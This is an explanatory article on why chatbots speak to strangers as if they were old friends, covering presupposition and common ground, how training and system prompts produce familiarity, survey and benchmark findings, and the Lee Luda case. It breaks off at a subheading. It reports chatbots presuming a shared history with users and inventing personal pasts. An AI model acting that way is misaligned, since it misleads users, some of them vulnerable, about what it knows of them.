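# Why chatbots sound as if they know you, and what follows when users treat them as friends

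## What a familiar manner is, and how chat models are made

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of human writing. These chatbots quite often address a stranger as a close friend would. A chatbot may use a pet name in their first conversation, or allude to a past that it and the user never had. Some users take this manner as a sign that the chatbot understands them, and some come to treat it as a friend.

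Suppose a new user types "I can't face tomorrow." A chatbot might reply "What's happening tomorrow?" or "You always get like this before a big day, and you always get through it." Both replies are kind, but the first assumes only that something in particular is happening tomorrow. The second also assumes that it's a big day and that the chatbot knows how the user has handled such days before.

"You always" implies that there were several earlier occasions and that the speaker saw them or heard about them. "Get like this" refers to a mood that both sides are supposed to recognise, although the user has written only four words, and "get" implies that the user is normally in a better state. "Before a big day" suggests that tomorrow holds something like an exam, a wedding or a job interview. The user has mentioned no such event, and tomorrow may hold a funeral, or nothing at all. A person thinking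 of suicide could type the same sentence. "You always get through it" says that the user has coped every time, and it implies that those days were hard, much as "she managed to finish" implies that finishing was difficult.

With a new user, all of this is guesswork, though it may be decent guesswork, since plenty of people dread exams and then pass them. It is easy to confuse how the reply sounds with how much information the model has about the user, or with what the user believes. Here the reply sounds like an old friend, but the model has only one short sentence about the user to work with. Neither the wording nor the information settles what the user believes. One newcomer will find the reply absurd, while another will feel that something has finally understood them. It is also possible to know a lot about someone without sounding familiar, as a bank clerk does with a customer's whole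 file open.

### Register, presupposition and common ground

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation of use, as Biber and Conrad explain in *Register, Genre, and Style*. To describe a register, they set out the situation, then the linguistic features common in it, and then the reasons those features suit it. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly and may talk about their own lives. The relationship between speaker and hearer also affects word choice, and people talk differently to a best friend and to a mother without being taught to.

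A familiar register is a way of speaking that fits people who already know each other, with endearments, shared references and assumptions about the other's life. These features are useful between friends because a friend can leave things out and the hearer will fill them in. When a chatbot speaks this way to a stranger, the features don't serve that purpose, because the two don't already know each other.

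Much of the work in the reassuring reply happens through presupposition. Speakers presuppose something when they mark it in their wording as taken for granted, in the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and keep it out of the main point of what they say. The usual test is to deny the sentence and see what survives. Gawron (2021), in *Notes on Presupposition*, uses the sentence "The king of France is a great Go player": that sentence and its denial both imply that France has a king. Gawron's list of expressions that carry presuppositions includes "again", verbs such as "stop" and "start", and clauses that begin with "before". A user who answers "No, I don't always get like this" has rejected the generalisation, and has left standing both the earlier big days and the chatbot's acquaintance with them. To dispute those, the user has to break off and ask, "How would you know?"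 (The idea that tomorrow is a big day is a looser case. No single word presupposes it. The user infers it, because the reply would otherwise be beside the point.)

Hearers mostly let such presuppositions pass. If someone arrives late and blames "my car", her colleagues accept that she owns a car, though she never told them so. Linguists call this accommodation, and *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) describes it as an adjustment that happens "quietly and without fuss". The latecomer knows whether she owns a car, but the chatbot's reassuring reply presupposes things about the user's past, which the user knows better than the chatbot does. One would therefore expect more resistance. Perhaps the vagueness helps, since nearly everyone has had big days and dreaded some of them, so nothing in the user's memory contradicts the reply.

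Friends would not need to make such allowances for the reply, because they would have common ground, which is what two speakers both know and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with the case of Betty, who emails two men separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now have the same information, but it isn't common ground because neither knows that the other has it. It would have been if she had sent one message addressed to both.

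The psychologist Herbert Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, gives a definition that shows exactly what the chatbot lacks. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that *b* holds.
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has that information.
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

Clark's example is a father and son looking at a conch shell on a beach. The basis is the scene in front of them, which shows them both that there is a shell, and each can see that the other is taking it in. For "you always get through it", the basis would have to be earlier bad evenings that the user and the chatbot had shared, and a new user has shared none with this chatbot. Clark also holds that people ordinarily treat something as common ground only when they believe they have such a basis, which is why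 you can normally trust what a friend presupposes.

In this account, there are two kinds of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two ophthalmologists who have just met can assume that they both know the anatomy of the eye. Personal common ground comes from what two particular people have seen, done or talked about together. Clark compares the memory behind communal common ground to an encyclopedia and the memory behind personal common ground to a diary. The comparison fits a chat model rather well, because its training supplies an enormous encyclopedia, but it has no diary about a particular user unless someone adds one.

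Friendship depends on personal common ground, the diary. On Clark's scale, strangers have none, acquaintances have a little, friends have a lot, and intimates also share private information. Couples even develop their own nicknames and private phrases. Knowing a lot about someone is not enough to make you their friend. Clark imagines a spy, Connie, who finds out as much about a woman named Ann as Ann's friend Ben knows. Connie is still not Ann's friend, because nothing she has learned is common ground between them.

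People also read presuppositions as evidence about each other. Clark and Ellen Isaacs studied thirty-two pairs of people, some with New Yorkers and some without, in which one person told the other how to put sixteen postcards of New York landmarks in order. A New Yorker would name the Citicorp Center, while an outsider would describe the picture. From such clues, people could tell New Yorkers from the rest 85 percent of the time after two postcards. Such evidence can be faked, and Clark points out that a man can use gambling jargon in a casino to pass for an expert. "You always get like this" gives the same sort of evidence about personal acquaintance, and a user can conclude from it that the chatbot knows them even if no one intended to deceive.

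Speakers who are unsure of their common ground check it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding. In a recorded exchange they cite, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and she answers no only after he confirms. Saying the question was not enough, because she also had to understand it. A grounding act is a turn that builds or checks common ground, such as a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement like "I see". People stop checking once they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, so an old friend may reasonably skip a question like "What's happening tomorrow?" that a stranger would need to ask.

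Language models have tended to skip it anyway. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another. They gave a model each conversation up to a given point and had it write the next message in place of the human expert. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. Where a human supporter asked what was going on, the model tended to assume an answer. The models date from 2023, so the figure is no guide to current products. The comparison is still useful because the model and the human had the same conversation to work from, so a difference in what they had been told cannot explain the gap.

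### How a chat model is made

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in a text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word based on all the words before it. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a base model.

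A base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering anyone. After "I can't face tomorrow" it might produce the next line of a novel, a forum thread or a set of text messages. In much of this kind of writing, the person who replies is a sister or an old friend who knows what is happening tomorrow. The text includes her reply but not the years of acquaintance that inform it. So a base model can already produce a familiar reply without knowing the person it is replying to.

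The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, these are dialogues in which an assistant responds to a user. The calculations are much the same as before, but the model now learns to write the assistant's turns in the manner of whoever wrote the examples. Training on formal answers produces a formal chatbot, while training on private chats between people who know each other would carry over their endearments and half-finished references. The choice of dialogues is therefore perhaps the most direct way to give a chatbot a familiar manner.

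The next stage is preference optimisation. Raters or users compare two answers to the same message, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer, often using a second model that has learned to predict their choices. If people like a warm, confident answer better than a question, the model will drift towards warmth and confidence. A hired rater also has little basis for objecting to "you always get through it", because a third party cannot tell whether it is true. Shaikh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions did not improve a model's grounding and that preference optimisation eroded it. Their finding is evidence about how a model comes to presume, but not about how it comes to sound affectionate, which is a different habit and could have a different source.

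A company adds two more ingredients after training, when it builds a product on the model. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places ahead of each conversation and that users normally do not see. An instruction such as "You are Mia, and you and the user have been together for two years" can make an otherwise rather formal model sound familiar from the first exchange. This requires no change to the model's training, and the company can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon.

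Memory is optional. Some products store facts about a user, or whole earlier chats, and insert what seems relevant into the text that the model receives. Apart from what the user types in the current conversation, this personalisation is the only ingredient on this list that supplies information about that particular person. In the worked example, suppose the records show that the user wrote in the same vein before two exams and later reported passing both. The reassurance then has some evidence behind it, although two exams are weak support for "always". If the user remembers those conversations and knows that the product keeps them, the case comes close to Clark's definition of common ground. (How close depends on whether a program can "have information" in Clark's sense, which covers believing and being aware; philosophers disagree about that.) If the user doesn't know that the records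 exist, the chatbot is more like Connie the spy.

### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Operators use these ingredients for different purposes. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold as a friend or partner. Its customers come partly for the familiar manner, so the operator has good reason to write a persona and store the user's history. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can run on a similar model, but it is meant for tasks such as drafting a letter, explaining a tax form or fixing code. Unlike someone who signs up for an artificial girlfriend, a person who asks an assistant about tomorrow's interview and is reassured as if by an old friend has not chosen the pretence.

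A March 2026 report by the Rithm Project found that 15% of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 in the United States were in relationships with "personified AI" characters, KEYT reported. In 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions, according to The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025). The second figure is much higher, but it includes anyone who had tried such an app, not only those in a relationship with a character on it, and the age groups also differ.

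The best recent figure for assistants comes from a May 2026 Elon University survey, which found that 27% of internet-using American adults turn to models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for social, emotional or personal purposes (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). That category is broad and could include asking for advice on handling a difficult colleague. Of the people in it, 39% agreed that AI "understands me better than most people" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). This figure measures what users believed, not how much any of those systems had on record about them.

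Counting messages gives a much lower figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The two results are compatible, because a person who asks ChatGPT for forty recipes and confides in it once is counted in the 27% but adds very little to the 1.9%.

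The widest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 33% includes both people who use companion apps and people who use assistants for company. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was middling. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not determine whether the loneliness came before or after the chatbot use.

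## How familiar speech is described and measured

The surveys above record what users do and believe, but finding out how chatbots speak requires examining their text. Most researchers who do this have looked for signs of a human speaker, a broader category than signs of a friend. An anthropomorphic behaviour is anything in a model's output that suggests a human speaker, such as a claim to feelings or to a personal past. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to the system. Either can occur without the other. A user may take a chatbot's "I'm thrilled for you" as a figure of speech, or may believe that a program with a very dry style has a mind.

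Many anthropomorphic behaviours would be normal between strangers. A stranger on a train might tell you that she loves pizza, but she doesn't know you well enough to say that you always get like this before a big day.

### Which markers imply knowledge of the user

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is based on 395 chatbot outputs from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts in which someone had described a chatbot as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each output, marking anything a reader might take as human. They identified 19 types of expression, including expressions of emotion, morality, vulnerability, embodiment and relationships. They also offer five "lenses" for spotting such expressions: suggestions of internal states, a social position, a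 material existence, autonomy and skill in communication.

This taxonomy sorts expressions by what they suggest about the machine. Only some of them also suggest that the machine knows the user, and this varies even within a single type. The examples below are all outputs that DeVrio and colleagues collected, but the last column is not part of their taxonomy.

| Marker | Example | Does it imply knowledge of this user? |
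|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | "I try to be respectful and polite" | No |
| Claims to feelings | "Feeling bored" | No |
| Claims to a body or a daily life | "I sit quietly for a while every day" | No |
| Validation | "That's totally understandable. Life can be a lot sometimes" | Only of what the user has just written |
| Endearments and claims of friendship | "Thank you, friend" | Of an acquaintance, but of no particular fact |
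| The user's name | "So, how are you doing this morning, Dee?" | Yes, of one fact |
| Shared history | "Maybe if we took it back to a previous conversation we had" | Yes, of a past with this user |

The second and third rows contain claims about the chatbot, which users can judge from what they know about chatbots in general. When one companion app suggested getting brunch, the user asked how an AI could do that. A claim of shared history is harder to judge this way because it may be true if the product has memory, but a product without memory can produce the same sentence. DeVrio and colleagues describe the use of a name as "apparent memory", although a product could also take the name from the user's account.

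Some expressions fall in between, implying a shared experience but no shared history, as when two strangers discover that they grew up in the same town. For example, when a user told Google's Bard about being used to cheaper brands of incense, it replied, "I used to be the same way." This gave the chatbot a made-up past that matched the user's.

The taxonomy is deliberately broad. It includes even "I'm just a language model!", since a system that describes its own limits seems capable of self-assessment. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) drew up a similar list of 17 behaviours from ChatGPT's replies, and one of their examples of embodiment is a reply that begins "I see." With definitions this broad, a high count of anthropomorphic messages is hard to interpret unless you know which expressions were counted.

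### AnthroBench: an automated test

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a test called AnthroBench, which counts 14 behaviours in four groups:

- **Personhood claims:** sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, and first-person pronouns.
- **Internal states:** desires, emotions, and agency (setting goals and acting on them).
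- **Physical embodiment:** having a body, moving, and sensing.
- **Relationship-building:** empathy, validation, relatability (sharing the user's opinions or experiences), and explicit reference to a friendship or romance with the user.

The test has four steps.

1. The researchers wrote 120 casual questions meant to draw out these behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Gemini 1.5 Pro then rewrote each question for eight situations, two each in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This gave 960 opening messages.
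2. The same model also played the user. It sent the opening message and kept the conversation going until each side had spoken five times, so every chatbot under test produced 4,800 replies.
3. Three judge models from different companies labelled the replies for 13 of the behaviours, answering yes or no three times for each. A judge's most common answer became its vote, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted yes. A simple word count took care of the first-person pronouns.
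4. The share of replies containing each behaviour gave the chatbot's profile.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 924 exchanges and found that the judges agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Crowdworkers rated the simulated users 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the chatbots in the same conversations 3.47.

The four chatbots tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, had very similar profiles. In all of them relationship-building was the most frequent kind of behaviour, followed by first-person pronouns. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only two behaviours that appeared in more than half of the replies from every model. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most anthropomorphic behaviour. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o and Mistral Large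 with other models playing the user, the amounts changed but the ranking of the four groups did not. These are all 2024 models, so the profiles describe an earlier generation of products. (The researchers behind a four-week trial of chatbot friendliness scored a much larger set, 100 models, for relationship-seeking, meaning displays of personality, feeling and interest in the user that build a bond.)

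### What several turns add

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five, so a test that stops after one reply would miss many of them. This pattern could occur even if chatbots don't become warmer as a conversation goes on, because there are four later turns and only one first turn. A behaviour that occurs at random in one reply in ten, regardless of turn, would first appear after the opening turn in about 76% of the five-turn conversations that contain it.

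Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply containing one anthropomorphic behaviour was more likely to be followed by a reply containing another. They suggest that rare behaviours, such as claims to a body, may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation. That could be right, but the simulated user was instructed to keep to the question in its first message. Repeated questions about the chatbot's childhood, for example, would produce several answers about a childhood whether or not the first answer influenced the second.

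A later experiment tested how the history of a conversation affects a model's reply to the current message. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose messages ranged from public facts about themselves to emotional vulnerability. They then gave models the same kind of message after different histories, such as a remark about work after either small talk or a painful confession. They scored the replies with AnthroBench and two related tests. The earlier conversation affected the replies, especially whether a model accepted or challenged the user's view of things, and the effect tended to last for several turns after the user returned to lighter subjects. For several behaviours, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when the user drew back. A person who confides something and then changes the subject may want the listener to change the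 subject too.

### The study with 1,101 people

AnthroBench measures text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the behaviours affect users. They instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many anthropomorphic behaviours and another to show few. Each of 1,101 adults talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes and then rated it on four scales: fake to natural, machinelike to humanlike, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. The first version averaged 4 out of 5 and the second averaged 3.25.

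Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated whether a human or a non-human pronoun would fit the description better. At the median, descriptions of the more anthropomorphic version were four times as likely to present it as human rather than non-human, compared with three times for the less anthropomorphic one.

This is good evidence that the behaviours, taken together, make a chatbot seem more human. But the two versions differed in many behaviours at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered. None of the scales measures whether the chatbot seemed to know or understand the participant, which is an important omission here.

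### HumT: a score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure tone without a list of behaviours. Their score, HumT, rests on the idea that a language model has learned what sorts of things people say and what sorts of things appear on screens and signs. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of a text *s* and have GPT-2, a small and old language model, calculate how probable each combination is. The score is

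HumT(*s*) = log [ (P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*")) / P("It said *s*") ]

where log is the natural logarithm. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of the text, and each probability is an average over 100 runs. (Cheng, in *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simpler version with only "She said" on top.)

In an invented example, GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of 4 in a million, "She said Hello!" 5 in a million and "It said Hello!" 3 in a million. The ratio is (4 + 5)/3 = 3, and the score is log 3, or about 1.10. For a line of computer code, the three probabilities might be 1, 1 and 4 in a million, giving a ratio of 0.5 and a score of about −0.69. The greeting's ratio is six times the code's. Because the top of the fraction adds two probabilities, a text that was equally probable after all three phrases would score about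 0.69, not zero, so it is safer to compare scores than to read much into a single one.

A variant of the score measures social closeness, a closer match for familiar speech, by comparing phrases such as "My friend said" and "My wife said" with "The stranger said". Across model outputs, it correlates strongly with HumT (0.87, where 1 would be perfect). It is therefore hard to separate sounding human from sounding close by tone alone in chatbot text.

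People tended to prefer the less human-like answers. Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples from five collections. Each example has two answers to the same message and a record of which one was preferred. In all five collections, the preferred answers had lower HumT scores on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, which has many conversations about contested values. Preferred answers there averaged 0.04 and the others 0.08, a difference of about 4% in the underlying ratio. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two numbers, but the paper's stated result is that preferred answers scored lower.) For greetings, the preferred answers scored higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

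Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and had annotators compare its answers to 500 messages with the original model's. Annotators preferred the less human-like answer 40% of the time and the original 36%, which is no clear difference. Some liked the original for being friendly, while others objected to an AI pretending to care.

A 4% gap is small, and people may not have been choosing by tone. One rejected answer consists of "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred answer to the same programming question explains what to do. In another pair, the rejected answer, which scored higher on HumT, contains a question about what the user means by "animating", while the preferred answer goes straight to the code. That question is a grounding act, so a lower HumT score can go with more presumption about the user.

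### What chatbots do in ordinary use

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 regular ChatGPT users, who requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the messages, and in a sample, its labels for anthropomorphic behaviour matched human labels a little over 80% of the time.

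By this count, 47.1% of ChatGPT's messages showed anthropomorphic behaviour, and 22.5% of users' messages treated ChatGPT as human-like. The two figures are not really comparable because the criteria differed. The most common sign in ChatGPT's messages was a personhood claim, such as the word "I". In users' messages it was the word "you", which accounted for 72% of the cases, and "please" also counted. There seem to be few other ways to address a chatbot in English, so these signs are weak evidence that a user thinks of it as a person.

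The change over time is more informative, because it compares each side with itself. ChatGPT's rate rose from about 30% to about 60% after the middle of 2024, while the users' rate stayed between 20% and 30%. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the model changed and the users did not. This looks right, at least for these fairly heavy users, because changes in how people used ChatGPT do not seem to explain the rise. Conversations about health and role play became more common after the release of GPT-4o, but the rate of anthropomorphic behaviour was similar across topics. It was higher when people used ChatGPT as a companion, but such exchanges grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's total between May 2024 and mid-2025, much too little to explain a doubling.

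Most of the behaviour was mild. Only 9.3% of ChatGPT's anthropomorphic messages contained relationship-building, or about 4% of all its messages. In AnthroBench, validation alone appeared in more than half of the replies. The definitions differ somewhat, and so do the conversations. AnthroBench's simulated users ask personal questions and often want comfort, while many real users want an email drafted. AnthroBench helps show how a chatbot responds to someone who invites closeness, but the donated histories better indicate how often closeness occurs in ordinary use.

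### Varying one behaviour at a time

Real conversations mix endearments, validation and claims to feelings, so it is difficult to tell what any one of them does. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 short conversations in which a model played both user and chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to show a single behaviour in each conversation. The 16 conditions were 13 companionship behaviours, such as claiming a romance with the user or describing a personal past, two behaviours that work against companionship (dismissing the user's feelings and stating that it is an AI), and a neutral control. The researchers combined each condition with seven kinds of use, from factual questions to emotional expression, and used the same opening messages across conditions.

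The separation was good but imperfect. An automated judge found the intended behaviour in 84% of the conversations that called for one. It also found validation in 57% of the conversations where the instructions specified something else, so the model seems to offer validation by default.

People then read the conversations and rated the chatbots. The first study had 628 participants in the United States, and the second had 3,646 across the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. In the larger study, companionship behaviours slightly lowered all four ratings: how likeable the chatbot was, how human-like it seemed, how far readers would trust it emotionally, and how far they would rely on its competence. The largest reductions tended to come from chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, often through endearments, as in an answer that begins "Well, my darling".

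This seems to contradict the experiment with 1,101 people, in which more anthropomorphic behaviour made a chatbot seem more human. The most likely explanation is that Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about a chatbot they had just talked to, while Anthis and colleagues asked people about a stranger's conversation. The readers could also see that nothing in the four to eight messages justified "my darling", which seems odd rather than warm when said to a new acquaintance. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a lonely user would feel on receiving the same words, but it does suggest that people notice unjustified familiarity when it isn't directed at them.

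### What the measures miss

The reply quoted in the first section, "You always get like this before a big day, and you always get through it", contains no "I", no claim to feelings or a body, and no explicit mention of friendship. An AnthroBench judge might label it as empathy or validation, but would give the same label to "That sounds hard", which assumes almost nothing. The judges' instructions also steer them away from the reply's false presuppositions, which are about the user and are never stated outright. Judges must count only what the chatbot implies about itself, take its words at face value and avoid inferences beyond what is "explicitly stated".

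HumT is limited in a different way because it scores only the chatbot's words. The reassuring reply gets the same score whether the product has stored two years of conversations with the user about exams or none. DeVrio and colleagues come a little closer to describing familiarity when they list "usually" as a word that refers to other times, and "always" would qualify too. But they treat "usually" as a sign that the machine is aware of time passing, not as a claim about someone's life.

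One behaviour in CompanionSim comes closest to a test of presuming. Anthis and colleagues take it from a scale that psychotherapists use for validation. At the third level of that scale, the chatbot states feelings the user hasn't expressed, as in "You must have found the story memorable." The automated judge checks whether the chatbot made such a guess, but not whether the guess was correct.

Researchers test how models respond to users' false presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) gave several widely used models questions with mistaken assumptions about health, science and general knowledge, and found that reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of these assumptions. Researchers can look up the facts for such tests, but a chatbot's presuppositions about a user are much harder to test because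 often only the user knows whether they are true.

Simulated users can avoid this problem because someone has to write their lives in advance. Kwok and colleagues gave each simulated user a profile with public facts, preferences, meaningful experiences and vulnerabilities. A judge with the profile and everything the user had said so far could mark each assumption in a reply as supported, contradicted or made up. Kwok and colleagues, however, used the profiles only to generate the users' side of the conversation.

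## Fine-tuning on private conversations

A chatbot may use familiar expressions because it was fine-tuned on messages between friends or couples. Besides teaching the model to write as they do, such training may lead it to treat anyone who writes to it as a friend or partner. Counting familiar expressions in its replies doesn't show how the model came to produce them.

### How the mix of relationships affects a reply

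Suppose a conversation opens with "ugh, long day". A partner might reply "poor you, was it your boss again?", while a stranger might reply "sorry, who is this?" To predict the reply, it would help to know which kind of pair is talking, but chat logs seldom say. The best available prediction is an average over the possible relationships, with more weight on the likelier ones:

P(reply | text) = Σ P(reply | *r*, text) × P(*r* | text), summed over all relationships *r*

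P(*r* | text) is the probability that the two people have relationship *r*, given what they have written so far. P(reply | *r*, text) is the probability of the reply, given that relationship and the same text. The formula is a basic rule of probability, and training pushes a model towards it because no other way of predicting does better on average. The network doesn't need a separate component for relationships, and nobody has to label the data.

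The weights depend on the opening message and on the training data. Take some invented figures, with only two kinds of pair. "Ugh, long day" has a probability of 0.02 as an opening between intimates and 0.001 between strangers, so it is 20 times as common between intimates. If 5% of the conversations in the data are between intimates, Bayes' rule gives

P(intimates | "ugh, long day") = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

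If 95% are between intimates, it gives

P(intimates | "ugh, long day") = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.997

Even when most of the data comes from strangers, three words make it about as likely as not that the pair are close. When most of it comes from couples and friends, the same words make it almost certain. Suppose that people who are close reply with something like "was it your boss again?" 60% of the time, and strangers 2% of the time. A model trained mostly on strangers' conversations would then give such a reply about 32% of the time, and one trained mostly on conversations between couples and friends about 60% of the time.

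Both models would be right about the people in their data. But if a company offers the second model to the public, almost every user will be a stranger, and the model will still predict as if 95% of pairs were intimates. Users can shift the estimate by how they write. An opening that is 100 times as common between strangers as between intimates would lower the second model's probability of intimacy from 0.95 to 0.16. A real model's estimates would probably be less extreme than these, because it learned from much other text before fine-tuning and because a system prompt can specify who the user is.

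The model's own replies can shift the estimate too. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how a model that acts on its own predictions can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about a hidden factor that shaped its training data. Here that factor is the relationship. In the example with 5% intimates, the model puts the probability of intimacy at 0.51 after the opening message. If it then happens to produce "was it your boss again?", which is 30 times as common between intimates, the probability rises to 0.97, although the user has typed nothing more. This could partly explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found in the AnthroBench test that one anthropomorphic reply made another more likely. A user who replies "who are you?" would lower the estimate, but a user who does have a difficult boss may just answer the question.

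In an informal experiment, *CloneBot* (2021), researchers fine-tuned GPT models on text messages between a student called Tyler and the people he wrote to. When they set the chatbot to speak as one of his friends, it still sounded like Tyler, who had written most of the data. Adding a marker for each speaker reduced the problem without removing it. The hidden factor here was the speaker's identity rather than the relationship between two people, but the most common case in the data still dominated, much as the formula predicts.

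### Allusions to events outside the text

The formula explains why a model might sound like a partner, but a real partner could also ask what happened. A model may also invent memories because people in private chats often refer to things that happened outside the chat.

A couple might talk at breakfast about a colleague named Dan. That evening one of them types "ugh, long day" and the other replies "was it Dan again?" Training a model on this exchange raises the probability of "was it Dan again?" after a message that doesn't mention Dan. In other chats the reply is about a landlord or a sore knee. The model can't predict these details because nothing in its input determines them, but it can reduce its error by learning that replies often contain some such detail along with "again" or "still". When a new user types "ugh, long day", the model can then add a plausible detail of its own and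 refer to a past that never happened.

This is an inference from how training works. If it is correct, telling the model exactly how it is related to the user would not solve the problem. Instructions to play a partner of two years, for example, would specify the relationship but would not supply memories of breakfasts together.

Existing experiments test parts of the argument. To test it directly, researchers could train two models on excerpts from the same private chats. One model's excerpts would include the events that the replies refer to, and the other's would leave them out. The researchers could then have both models talk to strangers and count how often each one referred to a shared past that didn't exist.

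*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect in a similar test, using sets of training data that were identical except for the share of claims the model already knew.

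*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in its training, so changing those answers to "I don't know" could make the model admit ignorance about other unfamiliar questions. In a private conversation, a reply like "Was it Dan again?" also depends on knowledge the model lacks. A model trained on many such replies might learn to guess, while one trained on "remind me, who's Dan?" might learn to ask. The parallel is only suggestive, because a fact that a network never learned is different from an event that someone left out of an excerpt.

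*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections of dialogue in which crowdworkers chatted about a topic with a short source text in front of them. Two linguists checked 200 replies from one collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, and found that 62% contained something the source text did not support. About half of the unsupported replies mainly expressed the worker's own opinions, feelings or experiences. GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same collection, went beyond the source in 81% of its replies. A model designed to stay close to the source went beyond it in only 36%, but often copied large chunks of the text without fitting them to the conversation.

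The crowdworkers drew on their own lives, which the model had no access to, and the model learned to write as if it had a life too. This is perhaps the best evidence that a model can learn this habit from human replies. The evidence is incomplete, because Dziri and colleagues counted anything missing from the source as unsupported, even if it was true, and did not train a comparison model on cleaned-up dialogues.

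The nearest evidence from private chats comes from *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models to imitate particular people. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the person's actual next message. The resulting models sometimes changed the subject or the situation without warning, and did so more often than models given only instructions and a sample of the person's messages. Shi and colleagues suggest that this happened because real conversations depend on outside events. This is the missing-context argument, but they offer it as a likely explanation and did not test it by varying the context. Changing the subject abruptly is also different from claiming to remember something.

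### Lee Luda

The best-known chatbot built from private conversations is Lee Luda, or Iruda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old South Korean student. Its developer, Scatter Lab, also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users, many of them couples, gave these apps their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission later investigated how Scatter Lab had used the conversations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. The company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from around 600,000 people, an average of nearly 16,000 each. It had not removed or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Luda selected its replies from a database of about 100 million messages from women in their twenties.

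Luda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the commission opened its investigation on 12 January.

#### Selecting replies and generating them

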